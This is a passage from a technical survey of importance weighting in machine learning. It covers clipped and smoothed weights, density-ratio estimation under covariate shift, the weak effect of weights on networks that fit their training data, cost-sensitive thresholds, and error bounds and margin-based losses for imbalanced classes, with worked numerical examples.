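Random guessing scores 0.206 on CIFAR-100, so the learner gained essentially nothing from a single batch. A policy that always picks the same label agrees with a random guesser on one record in a hundred, and those records have weight 100. Smoothing kept such weights from misleading the learner, but it couldn't supply the missing information. Later batches supplied it because they came from policies closer to the one under study. The adjusted method removes a part of the error bound that stays positive even when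 the old policy is optimal. It improved the score on CIFAR-100 by at most 0.05, far less than collecting new data did.

Exponential smoothing raises the weight, or only its denominator, to a power below 1. Raising the whole weight to the power 0.8 turns a weight of 100 into about 40. This whole-weight version is also the power-mean correction in the limit s = 0. Aouali (2026), in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, prefers to smooth only the denominator because the weight then stays proportional to the new policy's probabilities, which the proof of the generalization bound requires. Unlike a floor under the old policy's probabilities, this also preserves their order, so the rarer of two rare actions still gets the larger correction. Aouali acknowledges that the bound treats both directions of error alike and that separate bounds could be tighter.

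The exact form of the correction may matter less than one would expect from the number of proposals. *Unified PAC-Bayesian Study of Pessimism for Offline Policy Learning* (Aouali, Brunel et al., 2024) derived a single bound that covers the common corrections, to compare them on equal terms. In its experiments, the standard corrections were competitive with newer ones.

Liu and colleagues first fit a model that predicts the reward of every action, then use weighted data to correct its predictions only where the weight is below the threshold. Above the threshold, they use the prediction alone, so the bias there depends on how wrong the model is. Plain clipping in effect counts the removed part of the reward as zero. Using the model's prediction instead is an improvement if the model predicts well for actions that are rare in the log, but it has the least data to learn from for those actions.

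Reinforcement learning of language models clips similar ratios, but does so to keep each update small. The trainer usually takes several gradient steps on one batch of answers, so the model that wrote them lags slightly behind the model being trained. For each token, a word or part of a word, the ratio of the two models' probabilities acts as an importance weight. Proximal policy optimization, a 2017 algorithm on which many current methods build, typically clips this ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2 and takes the less favourable of the clipped and unclipped scores. Once a well-rewarded token has become 20% more likely, raising its probability further does not improve the score, while a badly rewarded token that has become more likely is still penalised in full. Because the aim is small updates, the range is far narrower than a threshold of order √(nd_2). Clipping token by token also avoids using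 the weight of the whole answer, which is the product of its token ratios. If the ratios varied independently with a second moment of 1.01 each, an answer of 1,000 tokens would have a d_2 of about 21,000.

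## When the weights are unknown or the model ignores them

The bounds so far assume that the learner knows every importance weight exactly. A lender usually has only records of past borrowers and a set of new applications, so it must estimate from these two samples how much more common each kind of applicant has become. The usual argument for weighted training also assumes that weighting the loss changes the trained model, but for some kinds of model it has no effect.

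Let v(x) be an estimate of the weight w(x). Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks Under Covariate Shift*, split the error of a fixed model's weighted empirical risk into two parts:

R(h) − R̂_v(h) = E_Q[(w − v) · L] + (E_Q[v · L] − R̂_v(h)).

The first part is a bias that stays the same however many labelled examples the learner collects. For a loss between 0 and 1, it is at most the average of |w − v| under Q. If v averages 1 under Q, as w does, this bound halves, because the overestimates and underestimates then have equal totals and the bias is largest when the model errs only where v is too high or only where it is too low. The second part is sampling error, which the earlier bounds cover with v in place of w.

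Suppose an estimate puts the weight in region A at 50 instead of 100 and compensates by raising the weight elsewhere from 0.901 to 0.951. The average of |w − v| is 0.1, so these errors can change any model's estimated risk by at most 0.05. The model that always fails in A reaches this limit, since its estimated risk converges to 0.05, half the true value.

An estimated weight can also work better than the true one when the learner already knows which region matters. Suppose the learner knows that A holds a tenth of the target and estimates A's share of the source from the labelled sample itself. If k of the n examples fall in A, each gets weight 0.1/(k/n), and the estimated risk of the model that fails in A is exactly 0.1 for any k above zero. With the true weight of 100 and 10,000 examples, the estimated risk has a standard deviation of about 0.03.

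Even perfect weights cannot correct for a change in the labels. In Enabe and Provasi's tests on real datasets, their guarantee failed once at a fixed sample size, and how often it held varied with how far the labels had shifted between source and target.

### Estimating the ratio directly

The obvious way to estimate w is to estimate the densities P and Q separately and divide. Small errors in Q then become large errors in the ratio wherever Q is small, which is where the large weights are. Most methods therefore estimate the ratio itself. One of them chooses v to minimise the mean squared error under Q, which expands to

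E_Q[(v − w)²] = E_Q[v²] − 2E_P[v] + E_Q[w²].

The last term does not depend on v. The other two are averages of v over the source and the target, so the learner can estimate them from unlabelled samples without knowing w. Other methods minimise a Kullback–Leibler divergence, or choose v to match the averages of many test functions under the weighted source to those under the target.

A fourth approach trains a classifier to tell target inputs from source inputs. If the two samples are the same size, the correct probability that an input x came from the target is p = w/(1 + w), so w = p/(1 − p). In region A, p is 0.990. An estimate of 0.980 would give a weight of 49, and 0.995 would give 199. Only about ten of 10,000 unlabelled source inputs fall in A, so the classifier has little source data for estimating p there.

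### A ratio with a ceiling

Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, start from a quantity that is easier to estimate. The relative density ratio, which Yamada and colleagues introduced in 2013, compares P with a mixture of the two distributions, (1 − α)Q + αP:

φ = w/(αw + 1 − α).

It cannot exceed 1/α, because the mixture always contains at least α times P. The formula is the same as the harmonic-mean correction for large weights, with α in place of λ. Here, though, the shrunken weight is only an intermediate step. The method has three steps:

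1. Estimate φ from unlabelled source and target inputs, using a kernel method.
2. Truncate the estimate slightly below 1/α, at the value that corresponds to a weight of D.
3. Convert back with w = (1 − α)φ/(1 − αφ), which gives a weight between 0 and D.

The conversion brings back the difficulty that the ceiling removed. With α = 1/2, φ is 1.980 in region A. An estimate 0.01 too low converts to a weight of 66, and one 0.01 too high converts to 203. The conversion multiplies errors by up to roughly D², so the truncation has to come first.

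The theorem makes two assumptions. The weights must have a finite moment of some order m above 2, and φ must be smooth enough to belong to the function space of the kernel. A parameter ι of at least 1/2 measures the smoothness. The error in φ is then of order e = n^(−ι/(2ι+1)), which is n^(−1/4) at ι = 1/2 and approaches n^(−1/2) for very smooth ratios. The root mean square error of the converted weight is of order

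e^(1 − 4/m).

This error shrinks only if m exceeds 4, although the theorem allows any m above 2. The restriction comes from the choice of threshold D. Truncation adds an error of order D^(1 − m/2), while conversion adds e · D². Liu and colleagues set D to e^(−2/m), which makes the conversion error larger. A lower threshold, e^(−2/(m+2)), makes the two equal and gives an error of order e^((m−2)/(m+2)), which shrinks for every m above 2. At m = 6, the exponent on e rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

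The smoothness assumption can fail even when the ratio is bounded. Liu and colleagues illustrate unbounded ratios with a uniform source on the interval from 0 to 1 and a target with density −ln x, so w = −ln x, and all its moments are finite. With α = 1/2, φ approaches its upper bound of 2 as x approaches 0, but the gap is 2/(1 − ln x), which shrinks more slowly than any positive power of x. At x = 0.000001 the gap is still 0.135. Every function in the space of a Gaussian kernel, or of the common Matérn kernels, changes between two points by at most a constant times some power of the distance between them. So φ lies outside those spaces, and the theorem does not apply to this example with the usual kernels.

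Liu and colleagues then use the estimated weights in a regression and examine how much unlabelled data is needed to keep errors in estimating w from slowing the regression's convergence. If all moments are finite, n labelled examples require about n^(1 + 1/(2ι)) unlabelled inputs from each distribution. For 1,000 labelled examples, this is roughly a million inputs at ι = 1/2 and 32,000 at ι = 1.

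A second model can reduce the dependence on the weights. The doubly robust method first fits a pilot regression to the labelled source data and applies it to unlabelled target inputs. It then uses the weighted source data only to correct the pilot's errors. *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2026) proves that the bias is at most four times the product of the root mean square errors of the weights and of the pilot. If each error shrinks like n^(−1/4), their product shrinks like n^(−1/2). The theorem assumes that the estimated weights are bounded and that the model class contains the true regression function. Whether the learner needs weights at all also depends on whether the second assumption holds.

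### When weighting changes the best model

Hidetoshi Shimodaira showed in 2000 that for models with a fixed number of parameters, weighting matters in large samples only if no model in the class is correct. Suppose that the truth is y = x² but the learner can fit only straight lines. The source inputs are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the target inputs are Gaussian with mean 1 and the same standard deviation. The best line under the source is the constant 1, because the parabola rises equally on both sides of 0. The best line under the target is 2x. As source data accumulates, an unweighted learner converges to the constant, which has a mean squared error of 7 under the target, compared with 2 for the line 2x.

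If the learner can also fit parabolas, it finds x² with or without weights, because the correct function is the best one under every distribution. The weights then only add noise. Suppose the truth is a line and the labels have random errors with variance σ². In large samples, the average squared error under the target is about 3σ²/n for the unweighted fit and 8.2σ²/n for the weighted fit. The weighted error is larger by a factor of e, which equals d_2 for this shift.

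Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, extend Shimodaira's result to kernel ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus λ times a measure of how large and rough the function is. The kernel determines the candidate functions, which can range from straight lines to very flexible curves. They prove that for any weights v with mean 1, the fit converges to the candidate closest to the truth under the distribution v · Q, which is the source when v = 1 and the target when v = w. The error bound has a separate term for the distance between the best source and target candidates, and more data does not reduce it. They suggest that very large models often cope well with covariate shift because they come close to containing the truth, so the two candidates nearly coincide.

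### Kernel regression with a correct model

*Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* (Ma, Pathak and Wainwright, 2022) shows that when the class contains the truth and no weight exceeds M, kernel ridge regression without weights learns at a close to optimal rate. This is because the source has at least 1/M of the target's density everywhere, so the squared error under the target is at most M times the squared error under the source. For a kernel with D free parameters, the guaranteed error is of order σ²MD/n, up to a logarithmic factor, and no method can do better on the worst pair of distributions with that M.

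The learner still has to know M to set the penalty. In a typical case with infinitely many parameters, the best λ is proportional to M^(−1/3), so M = 100 calls for a penalty 4.6 times smaller than without a shift. Ma and colleagues also show that a closely related method can fail. It drops the penalty and searches only among functions whose norm is no larger than the true function's. This restriction is harmless without a shift, but with M of order n^(2/3), the method's error on some problems never shrinks, while the error of ridge regression falls like n^(−2/9). The lower bound on the method's error, of order M³/n², exceeds the ridge rate only when M is above roughly n^(4/7), so the failure concerns very large weights, in the thousands for a million examples.

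If the weights have no upper limit and only d_2 is finite, the simple comparison of source and target errors breaks down. Ma and colleagues then weight the examples and clip the weights at √(n · d_2), the same order as the best clipping thresholds for estimating a risk. Feng, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Unified Analysis of Kernel-based Methods Under Covariate Shift*, extend the results to other losses and add a guarantee for the unweighted fit. For a kernel with D parameters, leaving out constants and logarithms, the guarantees are:

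| Condition on the weights | Without weights | With clipped weights |
|---|---|---|
| No weight above M | M · D/n | d_2 · D/n |
| Only d_2 finite | (d_2² · D/n)^(1/3) | d_2 · D/n |

The top left entry is Ma and colleagues' result for squared loss. Feng and colleagues' more general theorem has M² in that entry.

Feng and colleagues conclude that the unweighted fit is consistent but suboptimal when only d_2 is finite. But the n^(−1/3) rate is only an upper bound, and the unweighted fit converges faster with a finite number of parameters and no penalty. By the Gauss–Markov theorem, unweighted least squares has the smallest variance of all linear unbiased estimates, including weighted ones, if the noise has the same variance everywhere. The Gaussian shift with a true line is such a case. Its weights are unbounded and its d_2 is finite, yet the unweighted fit has the lower error.

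Feng and colleagues simulated weighting for flexible kernels with a penalty by fitting a noisy sine curve from 500 examples. With bounded weights, the weighted and unweighted errors were nearly the same. With unbounded weights and a finite d_2, the weighted fit was better at every penalty they tried. A likely reason is that a penalised fit cannot follow the true curve everywhere, so in a finite sample it behaves like a misspecified model and, without weights, fits most closely where the source data are concentrated.

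The guarantees with clipped weights also assume that the kernel's basis functions are bounded, which rules out functions concentrated on a small part of the target. Suppose a model fits one value for region A and another for everything else. Noise alone gives it a target error of about 101σ²/n, with or without weights, even though d_2 · D is only 21.6. The error is this large because only one example in a thousand carries information about the value in A, and giving that example a larger weight doesn't add information.

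### Networks that fit every example

A large neural network can often fit its whole training set. If its loss is zero on every example, its weighted empirical risk is zero for any choice of weights. Weighted risk is then the same for all the models that fit the data this way, so which one the learner gets depends on the training procedure.

For regression, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, give a short proof that weighted and unweighted gradient descent reach the same linear model if they start from the same parameters and the training error goes to zero. The proof assumes that the model has more parameters than examples and that the training inputs are linearly independent. Each gradient step adds some combination of the inputs to the parameters, and the weights affect only the proportions. Exactly one total combination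 fits all the labels, so both methods must end with the same parameters. The proof holds even if the weights change during training, and Zhai and colleagues extend it to very wide networks.

In classification, the usual losses never quite reach zero. They fall exponentially with the margin, which is the model's score for the correct label, so training can always lower the loss by making all the scores larger. Suppose there are two training points, a negative one at x = −1 and a positive one at x = 1, and the positive one has weight 100. The model's score is ax + b, and the loss is the weight times e^(−margin). If training starts from zero and follows the gradient continuously for a time t, the equations have an exact solution:

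margin of the positive point = ln(1 + 200t), margin of the negative point = ln(1 + 2t).

The boundary between the two predictions lies where the score is zero. Without weights, it is always at 0, halfway between the points. With the weight of 100, it starts close to the negative point and drifts back:

| Training time t | Boundary with weight 100 |
|---|---|
| 10 | −0.43 |
| 1,000 | −0.23 |
| 1,000,000 | −0.14 |
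| 10¹² | −0.075 |

The weight makes the positive point's margin larger by ln 100, or about 4.6, and this difference never grows. Both margins keep growing, so the difference matters less and less. In the limit, the boundary is the one with the widest gap to the nearest points on either side. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) explain in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* that weights cannot move this limit because a weight of 100 is equivalent to a hundred copies of the point, and copies do not change where the widest gap is.

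In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) prove this for linear classifiers on linearly separable data. Their bound on the distance from the limit shrinks like 1/ln t, where t is the training time, so halving the bound requires squaring t. They also show that the weights do change the final solution when the model cannot separate the data.

### The experiments and the replies

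The theory followed experiments by Byrd and Lipton (2018). In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, they trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each and weight ratios from 1:256 to 256:1. Early in training, the weights clearly changed how many test images the networks labelled as dogs, but most of this effect had disappeared after 1,000 passes through the data. On average, 82% of the differently weighted networks agreed on a test image, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. Flipping 5% of the training labels did not bring the effect back, because the networks fitted the wrong labels too.

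Removing examples of one class changed the predictions, and weighting the loss to compensate did not undo the change. The maximum-margin boundary depends on which points are present, so removing some can move it.

Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored part of the effect of the weights, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. The two-point example suggests why the penalty helps. The boundary lies at roughly −2.3/a, so an L2 penalty or early stopping keeps it away from the middle by keeping a from growing. But the effect of a weight of 100 then depends on the size of the penalty or the length of training, and Byrd and Lipton ask how to choose these to get the intended correction. Zhai and colleagues add that a penalty too small to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data leaves the model close to the unweighted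 one.

Wang and colleagues blame the exponential tail of the loss and replace it with one that falls like a power of the margin. If the loss in the two-point example falls like 1/margin, the ratio of the two margins tends to the cube root of 100, about 4.6, and the boundary settles near −0.65 instead of drifting back to 0. The cube root also explains why their theorem cubes the ordinary importance weights. If one class has a tenth as many examples as the other, each of its examples needs about ten times the margin to balance the classes, which takes a weight of about 1,000 instead of the ordinary 10. In their setting, the error with the cubed weights tends to zero as the sample grows, while the widest-gap classifier has an error of at least 1/8. In their experiments with neural networks, the new loss raised test accuracy by up to 9% over weighted cross-entropy, the standard exponential-tailed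 loss.

How far this applies to large language models depends on the stage of training. In pretraining, a model is typically trained on most of its text only once or a few times and never fits it exactly, so the interpolation argument does not apply and weights can shift the result. Fine-tuning on a small dataset is closer to the experiments. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases. With the more extreme weights, its predictions took more than 100 passes through the data to settle, but fine-tuning runs usually stopped after three or four. The weights would therefore still have had an effect at the end of a typical run, though the size of that effect would have depended on when the run stopped.

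### Weighting held-out data

None of this affects the use of weights to evaluate a finished model. If the learner holds out labelled examples from Q from training, the model does not depend on them, so the single-model bounds hold however it was trained. The training data cannot be used for this evaluation, because a network can fit every training example and still fail on new inputs throughout region A.

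In the two-region example, with 10,000 held-out examples, exact weights and δ = 0.05, the risk is at most the weighted estimate plus 0.080. With the faulty weight of 50 in A, the second moment of the weights is only 3.4, so the sampling margin falls to 0.045. Adding the possible bias of 0.05 brings the total to 0.095. This calculation is valid only if the learner estimates the weights from data other than the held-out examples.

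The bias allowance is the difficult part because the learner does not know the average error in w. It can test the weights by comparing any group's share of the weighted source sample with its share of an unlabelled target sample. If the weights are correct, the two should roughly match. In the example, the faulty weights put A's share at 5%, while the target sample would put it at about 10%. The comparison reveals the error only if someone checks that group.

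## Costly errors and rare classes

If a model outputs accurate probabilities, the user can train it without weighting the loss by cost and apply the costs when turning its probabilities into decisions.

### The threshold that the costs fix

Suppose a false alarm costs c_FP, a missed case costs c_FN and correct predictions cost nothing. If an input has probability η of being positive, predicting "positive" costs (1 − η) · c_FP on average, and predicting "negative" costs η · c_FN. Predicting "positive" is therefore the better choice when

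η ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this threshold for any sensible table of two-class costs. In the earlier screening example, a missed case costs 50 and a false alarm costs 1, so the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. For a patient with a 3% chance of illness, a negative result costs 1.5 on average and a positive one costs 0.97, so the test should flag the patient despite the 97% chance that they are healthy.

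The threshold can also differ between examples. In Elkan's credit-card case, the bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent purchase and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. If it approves the purchase, it loses the full amount when the purchase is fraudulent and earns 2% of the amount when it is legitimate. The bank should then refuse a $100 purchase if the probability of fraud is above 15.5%, and a $1,000 purchase if that probability is above 3.8%.

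Elkan also warns against measuring costs from inconsistent baselines. The German credit dataset comes with a table in which refusing a good customer costs 1, approving a bad one costs 5 and correct decisions cost nothing. But a refusal leaves the bank with the same money whoever applied, so both kinds of refusal should cost the same. If refusals cost 0, approving a good customer should cost −1. The faulty table overstates the total loss by 1 for every good customer, but this doesn't change the best decisions because the extra 1 is added whatever the bank does. Under both tables, the bank minimizes its expected loss by refusing applicants whose probability of default is above 1/6.

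A model that ignores its input can already limit the expected cost. Suppose a missed illness costs 50 and a false alarm costs 1. If the test flags each patient at random with probability 50/51, the average cost is 50/51 for ill and healthy patients alike. Bressan and colleagues prove that if a learner can guarantee a lower cost than this on every distribution of inputs, an algorithm can combine many of its models to bring the cost as close to zero as desired. The theorem assumes that each input has one fixed correct label. When both errors cost 1, the threshold is 1/2, the same as for a coin toss.

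Elkan recommends training on the data as they are and then applying the threshold. The alternative is to rebalance the training set so that the usual threshold of 1/2 becomes correct. In the screening example, that means keeping one healthy patient in 50. Elkan argues that rebalancing has little effect on the learners he examined. A Bayesian classifier models each class separately, so rebalancing changes only its estimate of how common each class is. Decision trees choose nearly the same splits either way, although the usual pruning methods can reduce a tree to a single leaf that always predicts the common class.

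*Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2010) shows when this advice fails. Applying a threshold to an unweighted fit is optimal in large samples if the model class contains the true probabilities. If it doesn't, the best model depends on the cost ratio, and the paper favors a weighted fit. The same condition determined whether importance weights improve a regression. A threshold of 2% requires accurate probabilities only near 2%, but an unweighted fit may be less accurate there in order to fit other patients better.

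The user may also be unsure of the costs or of how common the illness will be. In that case, *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* scores models by their cost-weighted performance averaged over a plausible range of class balances.

Zhou and Liu (2006), in *On Multi-Class Cost-Sensitive Learning*, advise checking that the costs are consistent before rescaling three or more classes. Suppose mistaking A for B is twice as bad as the reverse, and the same holds for B and C and for C and A. Then A needs twice the weight of B, B twice the weight of C, and C twice the weight of A, which is impossible.

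### Discarding cheap examples

Some learning algorithms do not accept weights. Zadrozny, Langford and Abe proposed rejection sampling for such algorithms in their 2003 paper, which also contains the tilting identity. The method keeps each example with probability c/c_max, where c is the example's cost and c_max is the largest cost. The kept examples follow the tilted distribution, so any theorem for unweighted learning applies to them.

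The method keeps a fraction c̄/c_max of the examples, where c̄ is the mean cost and c_max is the largest. In the screening example this is 1.49/50, or about 3%. Out of 10,000 patients, the method keeps all of the roughly 100 who are ill and about 198 of the 9,900 who are healthy. If a missed case cost 5,000 instead of 50, it would keep only about two healthy patients.

Rejection sampling can estimate an error rate more precisely than plain weighting, even though it discards 97% of the data. A model that predicts that every patient is healthy has an error rate of 0.336 under the tilted distribution. With all 10,000 patients, the plain weighted estimate of this rate has a standard deviation of 0.033. The unweighted estimate from the 298 patients kept by rejection sampling has a standard deviation of 0.027, and self-normalised weights on the full sample give 0.022. All three estimates vary mainly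 because the number of ill patients in the sample varies, typically by about ten either way. Rejection sampling does better than plain weighting here because it divides by the number of patients kept, which gives it part of the benefit of self-normalising.

Discarding patients affects the estimate of false alarms more, because that estimate now uses only 198 healthy patients instead of 9,900. Zadrozny and colleagues partly make up for the discarded data by training several models on separate rejection samples and averaging their predictions.

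### Balanced risk

Often nobody knows how much worse it is to misclassify a rare example than a common one. A common default is the balanced risk, the average of the error rates on the two classes. If the rare class has probability p, this weights each rare example by 1/(2p) and each common one by 1/(2(1 − p)). For p = 0.001, the weights are 500 and about 0.5. Under the balanced risk, the model should predict the rare class whenever its probability given the input exceeds p.

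Consider the error rate on the rare class for one fixed model. If p is known, we can estimate it by the sample average of a quantity that equals L/p for rare examples and 0 for all others. The range of this quantity is 1/p, so Hoeffding's inequality gives an error of order 1/(p√n). But the quantity is nonzero with probability at most p, so its variance is at most p · (1/p)² = 1/p. The standard deviation of the average is then at most 1/√(np). With n = 100,000 the two orders of magnitude are:

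| Probability p of the rare class | Expected rare examples | Range argument, 1/(p√n) | Variance argument, 1/√(np) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 0.032 | 0.010 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.032 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 3.2 | 0.10 |
| 0.0001 | 10 | 32 | 0.32 |

The range argument gives no guarantee once p falls below 1/√n, which is about 0.003 here. Bernstein's inequality turns the variance argument into a guarantee, with an additional term of order 1/(np). This term is smaller than 1/√(np) whenever np, the expected number of rare examples in the sample, is greater than one.

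The accuracy depends almost entirely on np, the expected number of rare examples. Estimating a fixed model's error rate on the rare class to within 0.05, with δ = 0.05, takes about 600 rare examples, however rare the class is. That means 600,000 examples in total at p = 0.001 and 600 million at p = 0.000001. The range argument would require 600 million even at p = 0.001.

### A bound for whole classes of models

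A learner that minimises the balanced risk needs a guarantee for every model it might choose. Aghbalou, Portier and Sabourin (2024), in *Sharp error bounds for imbalanced classification*, note that most earlier bounds had the rate 1/(p√n) or assumed that p stays above some fixed value. Their theorem has two assumptions about the losses of the models in the class. No loss may exceed a constant U, and the number of functions needed to approximate all of them to within a fraction ε of U must be at most (A/ε)^v, for constants A and v. The number v measures richness, much like the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the average loss over the rare examples in the sample is then within

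K σ · √( (v/(np)) · ln(KAU/(δσ√p)) )

of its true value for every model at once. Here σ is the largest standard deviation that any model's loss has within the rare class, and K is a constant that does not depend on the problem. The theorem also requires np to be at least 8 ln(1/δ) and at least (U²/σ²) · v times the logarithm in the bound.

Aghbalou and colleagues conclude that learning succeeds whenever np tends to infinity, but their bound needs np to grow faster than ln(1/p) because of the √p inside the logarithm. A simpler argument removes this requirement by conditioning on the labels. Given the labels, the rare examples are independent draws from the rare class, so an ordinary uniform bound applies to them with the number of rare examples in place of n. That number is at least np/2 with high probability. Conditioning also shows how to use results for fixed class sizes when the sizes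 are random, which Aghbalou and colleagues say is unclear.

Their more distinctive result is a fast rate, which requires a Bernstein condition. For every model, the average squared difference between its loss and that of the best model in the model class must be at most a constant B times the average difference. Models with nearly the lowest risk must then behave much like the best model. The condition holds, for example, for linear models with bounded inputs and parameters and a strongly convex loss, provided that neither class of examples lies entirely in a lower-dimensional subspace. Under this condition, the excess balanced risk of the chosen model is of order 1/(np), up to a logarithmic factor. With 100 rare examples, the error is of order 0.01 rather than 0.1.

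The fast rate applies to a risk that weights the classes by their observed shares in the sample, and Aghbalou and colleagues leave open whether it also holds with the true shares. It does under the strong convexity they use to verify the Bernstein condition. With 100 rare examples, the observed share of the rare class typically differs from the true share by about 10% of the true share. In general, this relative error is about 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of rare examples. It changes the difference in risk between two models by at most about 1/√(np) times the distance between them. Strong convexity bounds a model's distance from the best model by a multiple of the square root of its excess risk E. So E is at most the fast-rate term plus a constant times √(E/(np)), which implies that E is at most of order 1/(np).

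The experiments with logistic regression support the fast rate. Aghbalou and colleagues generated samples of 100 to 10,000 points with p equal to n^(−1/3), n^(−1/2) or n^(−2/3), so the largest samples contained about 464, 100 or 22 rare points on average. The excess balanced risk fell in proportion to 1/(np). The inputs came from unbounded, heavy-tailed distributions, which the theorem does not cover, so the rate may hold more widely than the proof shows. The numerical value of the bound is less useful because, for logistic regression, it contains a factor that grows exponentially with the limit on the parameters. That limit was 10 in the experiments, and e^10 is about 22,000.

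They also study a nearest-neighbour rule, which predicts the rare class if its share among the k closest training points is above its share in the whole sample. The important count is kp, the expected number of rare points among the neighbours. In simulations with 10,000 points, the balanced risk was low when kp was large, but stayed near 0.5, no better than guessing, when kp was small. At p = 0.001, a thousand neighbours contain only one rare point on average. The theorem for this rule assumes that the probability of the rare class does not exceed a fixed multiple of p anywhere, which excludes the easier case where a region contains only rare examples.

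### Margins instead of weights

Weights have little effect on a network that fits every training example, as the experiments of Byrd and Lipton showed. An alternative is to require a different margin for each class. Cortes, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Scales*, use a loss that is 1 for a wrong prediction, 0 if the margin is at least ρ, and falls in a straight line in between. The value of ρ is ρ₊ for positive examples and ρ₋ for negative ones. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

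plain error ≤ average margin loss on the sample + 2 · complexity + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The complexity term is a Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely the models' scores can follow random signs, after dividing each score by the margin for its class. For linear models with parameters of norm at most Λ and inputs of norm at most r, it is at most

(Λr/n) · √(n₊/ρ₊² + n₋/ρ₋²),

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. Larger margins reduce this term but make the margin loss harder to keep low.

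If a straight boundary separates the two classes, moving it towards one class shrinks that class's margin and widens the other's by the same amount, so ρ₊ + ρ₋ stays fixed. For a fixed sum, the complexity term is smallest when n₊/ρ₊³ = n₋/ρ₋³, which makes each margin proportional to the cube root of its class size. With 100 positive and 99,900 negative examples, the common class gets a margin ten times as large as the rare one. This makes the complexity term 42% smaller than it would be with equal margins. The reduction can't exceed half, however imbalanced the classes are.

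This rule targets the plain error rate, in which the rare class hardly counts, so it places the boundary close to the rare class. Most people want the opposite from a method for imbalanced data. Cao and colleagues, who introduced a margin-based loss called LDAM in 2019, analysed the balanced risk instead and made each margin proportional to the class size to the power −1/4. In the same example, the rare class would get a margin 5.6 times as large as the common class's.

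The choice of target also explains the criticism of cost weighting in *Balancing the Scales*. Cortes and colleagues prove that if the two classes have different costs, minimising the cost-weighted error does not in general minimise the plain error, even with unlimited data. This is because the two errors are lowest at different thresholds, which in the screening example are 2% for the cost-weighted error and 50% for the plain error. The theorem is a good reason not to use cost weights to maximise accuracy, but it is not an objection to using them when the errors really have different costs.

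The guarantee also provides little information about the rare class. Suppose Λr is 1 and the two margins add up to 0.2. With the optimal margins, the complexity term in the bound for the 100,000 examples is about 0.036, much larger than the 0.001 plain error of a model that never predicts the rare class.

Cortes and colleagues trained networks on image datasets in which the most common class had up to 200 times as many images as the rarest. The table shows the accuracy at a ratio of 200, with class sizes that decrease exponentially.

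| Training loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 94.8% | 78.8% | 61.7% |
| Weighted by inverse class frequency | 92.4% | 67.5% | 48.2% |
| LDAM | 95.5% | 79.2% | 63.7% |
| Cube-root margins (IMMAX) | 96.1% | 80.5% | 65.2% |

IMMAX, the new method, had the highest accuracy in every setting. The paper reports a lead of at least 0.6 percentage points over the runner-up, but its results include leads as small as 0.38. The test sets had the same imbalance as the training sets, so these figures mostly reflect accuracy on the common classes, and methods that weight rare classes heavily were bound to score poorly. Another test used linear models to distinguish one CIFAR-10 category from the other nine. IMMAX reached 91.0% to 91.3% accuracy, but a model that always predicts "no" would score 90%.

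### Changing the target

Later in 2025, Cortes, Mohri and Zhong proposed two losses that target the balanced loss in *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions*. The first, GCA, multiplies the cross-entropy by 1/p(y), where p(y) is the frequency of the correct class, and gives each class its own margin. The second, GLA, generalises logit adjustment, which adds the logarithm of each class's frequency to its score during training, so the model must learn a higher score for a rare class to compensate.

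Both losses are surrogates for the balanced error, so the paper bounds how far a model's balanced error can be from the lowest possible when its training loss is within ε of the minimum. In the simplest case, the bound is √(2ε/p_min) for GCA and √(2ε)/p_min for logit adjustment, where p_min is the frequency of the rarest class. At p_min = 0.001, GCA's bound is smaller by a factor of about 32 for the same ε, but part of this difference comes from how the losses are scaled. GCA's training loss includes the weights, so the same shortfall on rare examples can make ε up to 1/p_min times as large, and in that worst case the two bounds have the same order. GCA has a clearer advantage for models with bounded scores, where its guarantee still holds and that of logit adjustment can fail.

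The paper again recommends the cube root of the class size for the margins and says that a similar derivation supports this choice. That holds if the complexity term uses the largest weight for every example. If each class k instead keeps its own cost c_k, the term contains the sum of n_k c_k²/ρ_k², and the best margins are proportional to (n_k c_k²)^(1/3). For the balanced risk, c_k is proportional to 1/n_k, so the best margins are proportional to n_k^(−1/3) and rarer classes get larger margins, as in LDAM.

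In the experiments, the new losses had the lowest balanced error in all twelve settings. On CIFAR-100 with exponentially decreasing class sizes and an imbalance ratio of 100, the average error per class was 61.5% with plain cross-entropy, 62.2% with class weights, 56.2% with logit adjustment, 54.0% with GCA and 53.7% with GLA. Class weighting alone did worse than no weighting in eleven of the twelve settings, even though it is meant to reduce balanced error. This fits the earlier evidence that weights lose their effect on networks that fit their training data.

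The test sets limit what these comparisons can show. Cortes and colleagues reduced the test classes in the same proportions as the training classes. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class, so the rarest class has one test image at a ratio of 100 and none at a ratio of 1,000. This may be why the measured error of plain cross-entropy was lower at a ratio of 1,000 (38.5%). The standard deviations over five training runs do not include the uncertainty from so few rare test images.

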